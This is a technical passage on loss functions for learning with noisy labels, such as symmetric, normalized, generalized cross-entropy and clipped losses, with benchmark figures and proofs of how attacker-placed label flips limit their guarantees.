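Instead of interpolating, a trainer can add a robust loss to cross-entropy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, started from the idea that once some labels are wrong, the network's predictions carry information about the true classes too. Cross-entropy scores the prediction against the label, and they added a reverse term that scores the label against the prediction. This term requires the logarithm of zero, which they replaced with a negative constant A, often −4. For an ordinary label the reverse term then simplifies to −A(1 − u), a multiple of MAE, so the whole loss is

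α · (−ln u) + β · (−A)(1 − u)

The name is misleading, because only the second term is symmetric in the sense of the noise-tolerance theorems. The first term still grows without limit as u approaches zero.

Wang and colleagues were as concerned about networks underlearning some classes as about them overfitting wrong labels. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy gave over 90% accuracy on an easy class but only about 60% on the hardest. With their loss, accuracy ranged from 75% to 95% across classes. On CIFAR-100, however, Ma and colleagues found almost no benefit. At 60% symmetric noise, the loss gave 22.4% accuracy, compared with 22.2% for cross-entropy.

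Ma and colleagues also showed how to make any loss symmetric, by dividing it by its own sum over all possible labels:

normalized loss = L(f(x), y) / (L(f(x), 1) + … + L(f(x), k))

For every prediction, the normalized loss values sum to one across the classes, so the theorems apply directly. But normalized cross-entropy fits even clean data badly. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, by Hu and Ma, reports 29.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 71.4% for ordinary cross-entropy.

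The trouble is in the denominator, which depends on the probabilities of all the other classes. The loss can therefore fall while u stays where it is. Suppose there are three classes and the given label has a probability of 0.4. If the other two have 0.3 each, normalized cross-entropy is 0.28. If they have 0.59 and 0.01, it is 0.15, although the network now predicts a different class from the given label. (Ma and colleagues identified this loophole but described it the wrong way round, with the denominator largest when the remaining probability is evenly spread. It is smallest there.)

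"Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels" fixes this problem by pairing two losses. An "active" loss, such as normalized cross-entropy, directly rewards only the probability of the given label, while a "passive" loss, such as MAE or reverse cross-entropy, also directly penalizes the probabilities of other classes. The sum of two symmetric losses is symmetric, so the pair keeps the robustness guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, normalized cross-entropy plus reverse cross-entropy reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for GCE and 40.9% for cross-entropy. The right weighting depends on the data, and the experiments weighted the two terms equally on CIFAR-10 but 100 to 1 in favor of the active loss on CIFAR-100.

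### When the correct label need only be the most likely

Symmetry is a strong requirement, and it rules out most losses that are easy to train with. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced it with a condition on what happens at a single input. Let w_1, …, w_k be the probabilities of the k labels there, and let label t have the largest. A loss is asymmetric for these weights if the prediction that minimizes

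w_1 · L(u, 1) + … + w_k · L(u, k)

gives class t a probability of 1. (The bold-sounding u in this formula is the whole list of predicted probabilities.) The most likely label takes everything, and the exact sizes of the other weights don't matter.

The corresponding assumption about the noise is that at every input the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one. With ten classes, this allows a flip rate of nearly 90% if the wrong classes are equally likely, but less than 50% if every flip goes to the same class. Zhou and colleagues proved that an asymmetric loss is noise-tolerant under this assumption, and the trainer needs no estimate of the flip rates.

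Every symmetric loss is also asymmetric in this sense, but GCE is not, because its best prediction is below 1. Relying on this wider condition requires separable classes and a network flexible enough to make the best prediction at every input separately, whereas Theorem 1 of Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry holds for any family of classifiers.

Zhou and colleagues built asymmetric versions of GCE, MAE and an exponential loss. The practical gain over symmetric losses is modest. In Hu and Ma's tests on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, normalized cross-entropy reached 79.7% accuracy when paired with asymmetric GCE and 79.6% when paired with reverse cross-entropy.

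### Clipping

Many trainers use gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set threshold, to keep training stable. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping does not in general protect against wrong labels, even though it limits the influence of single examples.

Menon and colleagues considered a two-class linear classifier that learns from one example at a time. In this setting, clipping the gradient is equivalent to replacing the steep part of the loss with a less steep straight line in the classifier's score. The line still rises without limit, so an example far on the wrong side of the boundary can still dominate the total loss. The changed loss also stays convex, and Long and Servedio had shown in 2010 that convex losses of this kind can fail badly under random noise. Menon and colleagues concluded that for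 any clipping threshold there is a dataset with perfectly separable classes on which symmetric noise makes the linear classifier that minimizes the changed loss no better than guessing.

What works is to clip one step earlier, where the loss depends on the probability u rather than on the score. For a threshold τ above 1, cross-entropy becomes

1 + ln τ − τu, if u is at most 1/τ

−ln u, if u is larger

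With τ = 2, the loss has the same slope as MAE when the predicted probability of the given label is below one half, and equals ordinary cross-entropy above that. Its maximum is about 1.69. Menon and colleagues proved that the harm from symmetric noise has a fixed upper limit for this loss, but they did not prove that the harm is zero.

The designs differ in the factor in front of ∇u. At u = 0.9 it is close to 1 for all of them, but at u = 0.01 it is 100 for cross-entropy, 4 for GCE with q = 0.7, 2 for the clipped loss with τ = 2, and 0 for truncated GCE.

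Their experiments with neural networks support the theory's main point. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, cross-entropy reached 40.6% accuracy, ordinary gradient clipping 44.2%, GCE 60.0% and the clipped loss 72.2%. On CIFAR-100, ordinary clipping reduced accuracy at every noise level, and the clipped loss trailed GCE, with 18.5% against GCE's 29.9% at 60% noise. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) starts from the same distinction between clipping the parameter gradients and clipping at the probabilities.

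A third option is to clip the scores. If no score can be very large, no probability can be very close to zero, so cross-entropy has an upper limit. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) reports that this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise from 68.4% to 86.6%. Hu and Ma found a smaller gain in their test at a 40% noise rate, from 57.9% to 68.0%, and on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise the method did worse than cross-entropy alone.

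### Two designs from 2026

Hu and Ma published their losses in July 2026. They use two methods to build a multi-class loss from a function of a single number. The first, target separation, takes a base loss on the given label and subtracts a fraction *a* of the same loss on each other label. With *k* classes, *a* = 1/(*k* − 1) makes the result symmetric, and other values can make it asymmetric.

The second, called binary reduction, compares the given label with each other class in turn. If the given label has probability u and the other class has probability v, the loss depends on u/(u + v), averaged over all the other classes. Hu and Ma justify this with the hypothesis that when a network starts to memorize a wrong label, the probabilities of several unrelated classes tend to rise along with that label's. Such a rise lowers the ratio more when u is small. If v goes from 0.01 to 0.05, the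 ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.67 when u is 0.1, but only from 0.98 to 0.92 when u is 0.6. The loss therefore penalizes this pattern more when the network considers the given label unlikely.

The final losses, BEF and BQF, add the two parts and differ only in the base function. The table compares BQF with earlier losses in Hu and Ma's tests. The last two columns use labels from human annotators, and 40% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 set are wrong.

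| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | CIFAR-10, class-conditional 40% | CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 60% | CIFAR-10, human labels (worst set) | CIFAR-100, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.8% | 73.6% | 37.2% | 61.8% | 49.7% |
| GCE | 68.2% | 72.8% | 52.7% | 75.3% | 51.6% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 61.1% | 74.0% | 50.3% | 73.7% | 48.5% |
| Normalized cross-entropy | 63.0% | 65.4% | 51.6% | 65.7% | 22.8% |
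| Normalized cross-entropy + reverse term | 79.6% | 78.0% | 71.5% | 79.8% | 55.1% |
| BQF | 82.7% | 81.1% | 75.8% | 81.8% | 59.8% |

The choice of loss matters much less on some real data. On Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes with naturally occurring label errors, BEF reached 70.0% accuracy, GCE 69.1% and cross-entropy 68.0%.

The other design comes from statistics. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, March 2026) treats training as minimizing a divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It replaces the divergence that corresponds to cross-entropy with a family called S-divergences, which has two settings, β and λ. With β = 0, the gradient is the same as that of GCE with q = −λ, apart from a constant factor. Jana and Ghosh recommend β between 0 and 0.1 and λ between −1 and −0.5, so in practice the method stays close to GCE with q between 0.5 and 1. They also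 prove a bound under symmetric noise that grows with the flip rate exactly as GCE's does.

The extra setting seems to help mainly with training. For β = 0.05 and λ = −0.8, Jana and Ghosh report these accuracies:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | Fashion-MNIST, symmetric 50% | MNIST, symmetric 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 10.0% | 10.0% | 71.8% | 95.9% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 83.4% | 95.1% |
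| rSDNet | 66.2% | 44.8% | 84.4% | 94.5% |

MAE's 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing, so it learned nothing there, with or without noise. Jana and Ghosh did not test human labels. The "adversarial attacks" in their subtitle change the images, not the labels.

### Fitting the wrong labels late

The robust losses delay memorization more often than they prevent it. Hu and Ma tracked GCE and a pairing of normalized cross-entropy with an asymmetric loss on CIFAR-100 under five kinds of noise. Test accuracy rose quickly at first, but under several kinds of noise it then leveled off or fell as the network fit the wrong labels.

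Zhang and Sabuncu had seen this in 2018. In one comparison they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and reported the accuracy after the last of 100 epochs instead of the best accuracy. GCE ended at 64.8%, close to cross-entropy's 62.4% and below MAE's 74.3%. Truncated GCE, which had stopped using suspicious examples, ended at 79.1%. The problem was largely invisible in their main results, where they chose the stopping point with held-out data. Larger values of q postponed it, and at 20% noise q = 0.8 avoided it for the whole run.

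The weight u^q helps explain the delay. It is small for a wrong label only while the network gives that label a low probability, and it is never zero. Each step can therefore raise u a little, which increases the weight and weakens the protection as the network begins to fit the label. At q = 0.7, the weight is 0.04 when u = 0.01, 0.20 when u = 0.1 and 0.62 when u = 0.5.

### What down-weighting takes for granted

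None of these papers tested deliberately placed flips. The wrong labels in their experiments came from symmetric, class-conditional or instance-dependent noise, from images outside the known classes, or from ordinary mistakes in human annotations and web data.

For such labels, down-weighting relies on a plausible inference: if the network gives a label a low probability, the label is probably wrong. Under symmetric noise one can check how good the inference is. Suppose there are ten classes, 40% of labels are wrong, and the network's probabilities for the true class are accurate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given label is correct is

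0.6u / (0.6u + 0.044(1 − u))

The probability that the label is correct is 12% at u = 0.01, 60% at u = 0.1 and 99% at u = 0.9. GCE with q = 0.7 heavily discounts the label at u = 0.01, which is appropriate because that label is probably wrong. But it also cuts the label at u = 0.1 to a fifth of its normal influence, even though that label is more likely correct than not.

The calculation assumes that the network learns the true classes reasonably well before it fits the wrong labels, and that the flips are made without regard to which labels the network would give a high probability. Either assumption can fail without an attacker. On a hard class, Wang and colleagues found that a network trained with cross-entropy at 40% noise gave the true label a probability of only about 0.5 even for correctly labeled examples, the point at which truncated GCE starts to drop them. When labels are flipped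 between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, the network can give a wrong label a fairly high probability. Zhang and Sabuncu suggested that this partly explains why GCE did not improve on cross-entropy under class-conditional noise on CIFAR-10. They expected their method to work well when the network's outputs can separate correct labels from wrong ones, which they thought was often true of large datasets and expressive models.

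## What the guarantees say when an attacker places the flips

An attacker can make GCE down-weight correct labels more than wrong ones. If the attacker puts all 60 flips of the ten-group example in group 1, that group has 40 correct labels of A and 60 wrong labels of B. GCE with q = 0.7 is then lowest when the classifier gives A a probability of 0.21. At that point each correct label in the group has 33% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, and each wrong one has 85%. MAE does worse, because it is lowest when the classifier gives A a probability of zero. MAE is symmetric and only 6% of all labels are wrong, so some step in the proof of its noise tolerance must fail here.

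### Where the proof breaks

When the flip rate varies with the input and flips land evenly on the wrong classes, the symmetry condition gives

noisy risk = constant + E[(1 − η_x·k/(k − 1)) · L(f(x), y)]

Under symmetric noise, Ghosh and colleagues could move the factor in front of the loss outside the expectation because η_x is the same everywhere. When an attacker places the flips, η_x varies between groups, so the factor can't be moved outside. It is 1 in a group the attacker hasn't touched, and 1 − 2 · 0.51 = −0.02 in a group where the attacker has changed 51 of 100 labels. The negative sign reverses the aim of training in that second group, because the noisy risk now falls as the loss on the correct labels rises.

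If the classifier can choose its prediction for each group separately, every negative factor produces the same wrong answer. A factor of −0.02 has the same effect as −1, so an attacker can stop at 51 flips.

The attacker chooses which labels to flip, so a flip has no probability, and "rate" here means the share of wrong labels in a group. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* gives some support for this definition. It shows that, for algorithms that use the data only through averages, an attacker who sees the sample before choosing which labels to change is no stronger than one who puts the same amount of label error into the distribution before the sample is drawn.

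The table shows the probability of the true class that minimizes each loss in a group of 100.

| Wrong labels in the group | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.94 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 |

With 6 wrong labels, the average under random flips, all three losses give the right answer. With 51, all three give the wrong answer, so the robust losses don't improve accuracy in either case. They also remove some information the defender could use. A prediction of 0.49 shows that the group's labels are almost evenly split, and someone checking the classifier's least confident predictions would find it. MAE moves from certainty in the right class to certainty in the wrong one when two labels change, and its output gives no sign of the split.

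More classes don't necessarily force an attacker to flip more labels. With ten classes, an attacker who spread the flips evenly over the nine wrong ones would need to flip 91 labels in a group of 100 before the correct label was no longer the most common, but relabeling 51 of 100 cats as dogs is enough. That 51% flip rate is well below the 90% limit, so the rate condition for varying noise still holds, but the requirement that flips be evenly spread does not.

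For the guarantees to hold, the correct label must therefore be more likely than any single wrong one at every input. Zhou and colleagues rely on this condition for asymmetric losses, which include the symmetric ones. They expect it to hold because the estimated share of wrong labels in real datasets stays below 40%, but that estimate describes whole datasets, or at most whole classes. They define the condition for a class first and then assume it for each input. An attacker can exploit this, because a class can meet the condition even when some of its inputs do not.

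### Attacks that never win a majority

An attacker might leave the correct label in the majority in every group, perhaps to avoid notice or because the budget is too small. Suppose 49 of the flips go into group 1 and 11 into group 2. The factors in front of the loss are then 0.02 and 0.78, both positive. With two classes there is only one wrong class per example, so the flips are automatically spread evenly over the wrong classes, and some classifier gets every group right. The theorem for varying rates applies even though an attacker chose the locations, because its proof requires only a property of the finished labels. MAE therefore still gives the right answer in all ten groups. (With softmax outputs the clean MAE risk can only approach zero, but here that doesn't change the predicted classes.)

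The margin in group 1 is very thin, though, because a classifier that gets the group wrong disagrees with 51 labels and one that gets it right disagrees with 49. Zhu and colleagues measure this with relative signal strength, the certainty left in the noisy labels divided by the certainty in the clean ones. With two classes and no real ambiguity, it equals 1 − 2η_x, or zero if that is negative. In their bound for plain error minimization, the finite-sample term is inversely proportional to the signal strength, so at a strength of 0.02 it is 50 times what it would be with clean labels. The theorem still holds if an attacker flips just under half of a group's labels, but the result then depends on a handful of examples.

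An attacker can do harm more easily when the other condition, zero clean risk, fails. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish groups 4, 5 and 6 and must give them all the same prediction. The true class is A in groups 4 and 5 and B in group 6, so the best prediction is A, which gets group 6 wrong for an error rate of 10%. If the attacker flips 26 labels in group 4 and 25 in group 5, the three groups together have 149 A labels and 151 B labels. The classifier with the fewest apparent mistakes now predicts B and gets groups 4 and 5 wrong, which doubles the error rate to 20% even though no group has more than 26% wrong labels.

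For zero-one loss, the bound that Ghosh and colleagues proved for non-zero clean risk is 0.10/0.48, or 20.8%, and the attack nearly reaches it. Zhou and colleagues proved that when the clean risk is non-zero, training still picks a classifier that minimizes a version of the clean risk in which every example has a positive weight. This holds for two classes, any family of classifiers and a loss such as MAE, provided the correct label has the majority at every input. In the example, the attacker has set those weights to 0.48 for group 4 and 0.50 for group 5, so together they no longer balance the full weight of group 6.

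### A limit that holds wherever the flips are

Some protection survives any placement. It follows from a short calculation that uses neither symmetry nor chance.

Take a loss that always lies between 0 and B, and let an attacker change at most a share b of the training labels. Write clean(f) for the average loss of classifier f on the training examples with their correct labels, and noisy(f) for its average loss on the labels as given. Changing one of n labels moves the average by at most B/n, and the attacker changes at most bn of them, so for every classifier

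|noisy(f) − clean(f)| ≤ bB

Let f* be the classifier with the lowest clean(f), and g the one that training picks, with the lowest noisy(f). Then

clean(g) ≤ noisy(g) + bB ≤ noisy(f*) + bB ≤ clean(f*) + 2bB

The outer steps use the inequality above, and the middle one holds because g minimizes the noisy average. So g, the classifier that training picks, is worse than the best one by at most 2bB. The factor of 2 arises because the attacker can make the best classifier look worse by up to bB and also make g look better by up to bB.

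For zero-one loss, B is 1, and the error rate rises by at most 2b. In the ten-group example, flipping 51 of 1,000 labels (5.1%) gives an error rate of 10%, just under the limit of 10.2%. In the example with three merged groups, 51 flips also add 10 points of error.

For GCE the largest possible loss is 1/q, so its clean risk rises by at most 2b/q. That is a limit on the loss, and a user cares about mistakes. When the classifier picks the wrong class, the correct one can have a probability of at most one half, so each mistake costs at least (1 − 2^(−q))/q. If the best clean risk is zero, dividing the one by the other gives

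error rate ≤ 2b / (1 − 2^(−q))

Counting the flipped examples separately gives a tighter bound. A perfect, fully confident classifier has a noisy risk of at most b/q, because it incurs loss only on the flipped labels. Training picks a classifier whose noisy risk is no higher, so the correctly labeled examples also contribute at most b/q to its risk. Its mistakes on those examples therefore make up at most b/(1 − 2^(−q)) of the data, and its mistakes on the flipped examples add at most b.

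| q | Largest loss | Error limit, 2b/(1 − 2^(−q)) | Sharper limit, b + b/(1 − 2^(−q)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half of MAE) | 1 | 4b | 3b |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 5.2b | 3.6b |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.8b | 4.4b |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29.9b | 15.9b |

Both bounds grow without limit as q approaches zero and GCE becomes cross-entropy. At a budget of 5.1% and q = 0.7, the tighter bound on the error rate is 18%, while the attack on group 1 produces an error rate of 10%.

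Part of that gap is real risk that happened not to appear in the ten groups. Suppose training chooses between two candidates, and the attacker has flipped 60 of 1,000 labels. One candidate is perfect and fully confident. The other follows the 60 wrong labels with full confidence, gives the correct class a probability of 0.499 on 119 more examples, and is perfect on the rest. Under half of MAE, the perfect candidate has a total loss of 60 on the given labels and its rival has 119 · 0.501, or 59.6. Training therefore picks the rival, which gets 179 examples wrong, just below the limit of 3b. Under zero-one loss, it would have picked the perfect candidate, which has 60 apparent mistakes against the rival's 119. The smooth loss goes wrong because a mistake made with little confidence adds only about half as much loss as a fully confident one.

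### Bounded or symmetric

The argument above does not use the symmetry condition. Squared error is not symmetric, but it never exceeds 2 and is at least 0.5 on a mistake, so the same argument limits its error rate to 5b when the best clean risk is zero. MAE is both symmetric and bounded, because a nonnegative symmetric loss can't exceed its constant sum over all labels on any one label. Telling which property provides the guarantee requires a symmetric loss without a bound.

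The unhinged loss of van Rooyen and colleagues is such a loss. With two classes it equals 1 − z, where z is the score multiplied by the label, so it is unbounded in both directions. For any score, its values on the two labels sum to 2. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that it is the only convex loss with a strong form of robustness to symmetric noise.

A single placed flip can ruin it. Take a classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, with w between −1 and 1, and 100 training points:

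- 50 points at x = 1, labeled +1
- 49 points at x = −1, labeled −1
- one point at x = 100, labeled +1

The unhinged loss is lowest at w = 1 if the sum of label times x is positive, and at w = −1 if it is negative. With correct labels the sum is 199, and the classifier gets every point right. An attacker with a budget of 1% can flip the label of the far point, which changes the sum to 50 + 49 − 100 = −1. The best w is then −1, and the classifier gets all 100 points wrong.

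The ramp loss is the unhinged loss with cut-offs at 0 and 2, and it is also symmetric. With β = 1 and the same flip, w = 1 has a total loss of 2 and w = −1 has a total loss of 198, so minimizing the loss still selects the correct classifier, w = 1. Since the two losses differ only in the cut-offs, the damage from placed flips is limited by the bound on the loss rather than by the symmetry that makes random flips cancel.

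Cross-entropy is also unbounded, so the calculation gives no limit for it. It can still do as well as MAE. In the ten groups it makes exactly the same mistakes, because each group has its own prediction and a huge loss in one group can't affect the others. The missing bound matters when examples share parameters, as the 100 points share w. A trainer can also supply a bound from outside the loss.

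Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, take this approach. They require only that, for any given prediction, the losses on the two labels differ by at most a constant C. The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) meets this requirement if the inputs and the weights of a linear classifier are bounded. C depends on those bounds, so the guarantee is weak if the trainer allows large weights.

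Their theorem covers random flips whose rates vary with both the input and the true class, and its bound is related to 2bB. Training on the noisy labels instead of clean ones raises the clean risk by at most 3Cρ plus a term for sampling error, where ρ is the largest sum of the two classes' flip rates at any input. The budget b is instead the average flip rate, which is much lower than ρ when the flips are concentrated. In the Massart row of the ten-group table, where group 1 has a flip rate of 48%, 3Cρ for zero-one loss is 144%, which rules out nothing. The overall share of wrong labels in that row is 6%, so 2b is 12%.

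### Who picks the examples

Two results in Diochnos look hard to reconcile, though both concern learners that minimize training mistakes. Under Sloan's theorem on malicious classification noise, a noise rate of 45% is harmless. In the attack on strings of bits, the budget is just over ε/2, so 6% is enough to make the learner miss a target error of 10%.

Sloan's theorem assumes a finite set H of candidate classifiers that includes the true rule. If the noise rate is at most η_b, then

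m ≥ 2 · ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε² · (1 − 2η_b)²)

examples are enough for the candidate with the fewest training mistakes to have an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The ten-group example has 2^10 = 1,024 candidates, one for each way of assigning classes to groups. To be 95% sure of an error rate below 10%, which here means getting every group right, a learner needs about 2,700 examples at a noise rate of 6% and about 212,000 at 45%.

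The proof compares the adversary with random noise that flips each label with probability η. Under random noise, if the sample is large enough, the true rule almost certainly disagrees with fewer of the observed labels than any candidate with an error rate of ε or more. The adversary can flip only the labels that random noise would have flipped, so its only choice is which of those to leave correct. Leaving a label correct removes one disagreement from the true rule's count. Doing so also removes one from a bad candidate's count if the candidate predicts that label correctly, and adds one if it doesn't. The true rule's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two, so the adversary's best strategy is to flip every label it can, as random noise would.

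In this attack, the adversary chooses which labels to flip. For a target error of ε = 10% and a budget of 6%, strings of 2,500 random bits are long enough. The seven most common counts of ones, from 1,247 to 1,253, together cover 11.1% of all strings. The attacker flips just over half of the labels at each of these counts and no others, which uses about 5.6% of the data. Every classifier that minimizes training mistakes then misclassifies every string with one of these counts. By the sufficient condition in the proof, the attack succeeds with probability 95% on a sample of about 1.2 million.

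More data therefore helps the learner in Sloan's theorem but helps the attacker here. When each label is flipped at random with probability below one half, a large group almost never has most of its labels flipped. An attacker who picks which examples to flip isn't limited in this way. A larger sample only makes the group sizes more predictable, and so also the number of flips needed for a majority in each group.

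No choice of loss can fix this. Suppose group 1 has 50 labels of A and 50 of B, and all other labels are correct. An attacker with a budget of b = 5% could have produced this dataset from a group whose true class is A, or from one whose true class is B. The data are the same in both cases, so whichever class the learner predicts for group 1, it misclassifies a tenth of all inputs in one of them. Its worst-case error rate is therefore 2b. A learner that chooses A or B with equal probability for each new input in group 1 would misclassify 5% of all inputs in both cases, which halves the worst case to b.

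Im and Grigas used the same construction of two clean distributions with identical noisy versions. They proved that for every learner, there is some problem with varying flip rates where its error rate is at least ρ/16 above the best possible. More data doesn't lower this bound, which holds even if some inputs have labels that are certain before the noise is added. They conclude that without further assumptions, loss correction and other elaborate methods have no advantage over plain minimization in how the error grows with the noise level. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar view for any number of classes k. In their worst case, the noisy labels in a region carry no information about the true labels, and every learner misclassifies at least a fraction (k − 1)/k of that region.

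These limits go back to *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999), which studied an adversary that picks which examples to corrupt and may change their inputs as well as their labels. Blanc and colleagues credit that paper with the result that 2η is the best error rate any fixed classifier can guarantee. The table compares this figure with the other cases for a rate or budget of 6%.

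| What the adversary may change | Who picks the examples | Best guaranteed error rate | At 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Chance | Close to 0 with enough data | 0 |
| Whole examples | Chance | η/(1 − η) | 6.4% |
| Labels | The adversary | 2b | 12% |
| Whole examples | The adversary | 2η | 12% |

Being able to rewrite inputs as well as labels helps an attacker greatly when the corrupted examples are chosen at random, but it adds nothing to the worst case when the attacker chooses them, because label flips alone already reach the limit. The two attacks can still differ on a particular dataset, since a label flipper needs a region where flipped labels can form a majority, and the data may not contain a convenient one.

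Symmetric losses do have one advantage here, which follows from work by Blanc and colleagues on algorithms that "ignore contradictory examples". Adding the same input to the training data twice, once with each label, doesn't change the output of such an algorithm. Minimizing a two-class symmetric loss has this property because the pair adds the same constant to every classifier's total loss. Cross-entropy lacks it because the pair pulls the prediction towards 50–50.

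Blanc and colleagues had shown that, for a fixed distribution of inputs, choosing which examples to corrupt can help an adversary by an arbitrarily large factor. For algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, this advantage is limited. If an efficient one tolerates an adversary who rewrites a random share η of the data, then some efficient algorithm tolerates an adversary who chooses which examples to rewrite, up to a share just under η/2. The noise-tolerance theorems don't establish this demanding premise for minimizing MAE. They cover random flips, not rewritten examples, and they don't show that the minimum can be found efficiently.

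### From the training sample to new inputs

The 2bB bound applies to the classifier with the lowest possible noisy average, which training rarely finds. If training stops at a classifier whose noisy average is above the minimum by s, the same chain of inequalities gives a bound of 2bB + s. For a loss that trains as badly as MAE does on CIFAR-100, s can be larger than the attacker's contribution. A low bound on the damage from flips is then of little use, because the classifier is poor even without an attack.

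The bound also applies to the training examples, whereas users apply a classifier to new ones. If the average loss on the sample is within G of the expected loss on fresh data for every classifier in the family, the clean risk on fresh data exceeds the best possible by at most 2bB + 2G. G is small for a linear classifier with limited weights and plenty of data. It is also small in the ten-group example, because 1,024 candidates are few enough to rank with a moderate sample.

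For a large network that can memorize its training labels, G may be as large as B. Suppose a classifier memorizes the given labels of all 1,000 examples, including the 60 wrong ones, and predicts B for any input it hasn't seen. Its noisy risk is zero, the lowest possible. Its error on the training examples, measured against their correct labels, is 6%, which is half the 2b limit. It gets half of new inputs wrong, and would do so even without an attacker.

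The same thing happens to the condition that the correct label must have a majority at every input. In most image datasets each photograph appears once, with one label. The share of wrong labels at a given photograph is then zero or one, so any flip, random or placed, makes the wrong label the majority there. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyzes this situation. When each input has one label and the network can fit them all, minimizing the total loss splits into a separate problem for each example, and cross-entropy is lowest when the network copies the label. MAE and GCE are lowest at the same point. Under random noise, the theorems can still apply the condition to the probabilities from which the labels were drawn. Placed flips aren't drawn from such probabilities, so the condition is meaningful only across examples that the network treats alike, and nobody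 can tell from the data which ones those are.

The error on new inputs then depends on how the network generalizes from memorized labels, and in theory the choice of loss has little effect on that. At least one paper, *Deep lifts* (2026), has a result for adversarial labels. It studies networks drawn at random from those that closely fit the training labels after an adversary has altered any subset of them by a limited amount. If a smaller network can approximate the true function, the error on new inputs still has an upper bound with high probability. The bound includes an extra term that grows with the fraction of altered labels, because the network needs spare width to memorize them. The theorem covers regression, where labels are numbers that an adversary can shift only so far, and its error bound does not fall to zero.

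## Linear classifiers: what is proved about placed flips

If some candidate classifier is perfect on the correct labels, choosing the one with the fewest apparent mistakes gives an error of at most 2b on the training examples. For linear classifiers, that minimum is hard to find. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) notes that, with adversarial labels, finding a linear classifier nearly as good as the best one is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method. Trainers minimize a smoother loss instead, and theorists have worked out in some detail how much accuracy this can lose.

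A linear classifier computes a weighted sum w·x of the input's features and predicts +1 or −1 according to its sign. Theorists call it a halfspace because the inputs it labels +1 lie on one side of a flat boundary. Most of the theorems below concern boundaries that pass through the origin. Logistic regression, linear SVMs, and training only the last layer of a two-class neural network all produce halfspaces.

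Under adversarial label noise, the wrong labels can be anywhere. The amount of noise is opt, the share of the given labels that the best halfspace gets wrong. If the true rule is a halfspace and an attacker flips a share b of the labels, opt is at most b. The theorems usually bound the error measured against the given labels, and the error measured against the correct labels is at most b higher.

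### Three points that defeat convex losses

Long and Servedio (2010) studied losses that depend only on z, the score multiplied by the label, in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. Such a loss is a convex potential if it is convex and smooth, never increases, has a negative slope at z = 0 and approaches zero as z grows. Two-class cross-entropy and the exponential loss used by the boosting method AdaBoost are both convex potentials.

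They proved that for every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and one half, there is a dataset that some halfspace classifies perfectly, but on which minimizing the loss under random flips gives a classifier that is wrong on half the examples. The dataset has only three distinct points, all with the correct label +1:

| Point | Share of the examples | Long and Servedio's name |
|---|---|---|
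| (1, 0) | 1/4 | Large-margin example |
| (γ, 5γ) | 1/4 | Puller |
| (γ, −γ) | 1/2 | Penalizers |

The weights w = (1, 0) get all three right. The small number γ depends on the loss and the noise rate.

With cross-entropy, 10% noise and γ = 0.05, the ideal prediction at every point is a probability of 0.9, which requires a score of 2.2. If the second weight were zero, the first weight would have to be 44 to give the penalizers that score. The point (1, 0) would then also have a score of 44, and each of its flipped copies a loss of 44. The first weight therefore stays small, and training can lower the loss on the other two points mainly through the second weight. Making that weight positive lowers the loss on the puller and raises it on the penalizers. The puller has the larger effect because it is five times as far from the horizontal axis and there are only twice as many penalizers. The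 loss is lowest at w = (2.92, 3.54), where the classifier gives the penalizers a probability of 0.49 and so misclassifies them.

An attacker can do this damage with fewer flips than random noise would require. Suppose the attacker flips a tenth of the labels at (1, 0) and no others, which takes a budget of 2.5%. The minimum moves to w = (3.24, 4.71), and the classifier still gets half of the data wrong. Minimizing the number of mistakes would give a perfect classifier, since a large majority of the labels at every point are still correct.

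Long and Servedio also proved that neither stopping training early nor capping the sum of the absolute weights in advance removes the problem. They tested a version with 21 binary features and 4,000 examples. At 10% noise, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly on mistakes.

### Is the loss to blame, or the model?

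Dropping convexity isn't enough by itself to make a loss robust to label noise, although many readers concluded that convex losses were at fault. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) replaced the convex potential with a non-convex one and did much better than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on Long and Servedio's problem. But when van Rooyen and colleagues tested a non-convex variant of the logistic loss on a similar three-point dataset, its error rate rose from zero at 20% noise to 22% at 30% noise.

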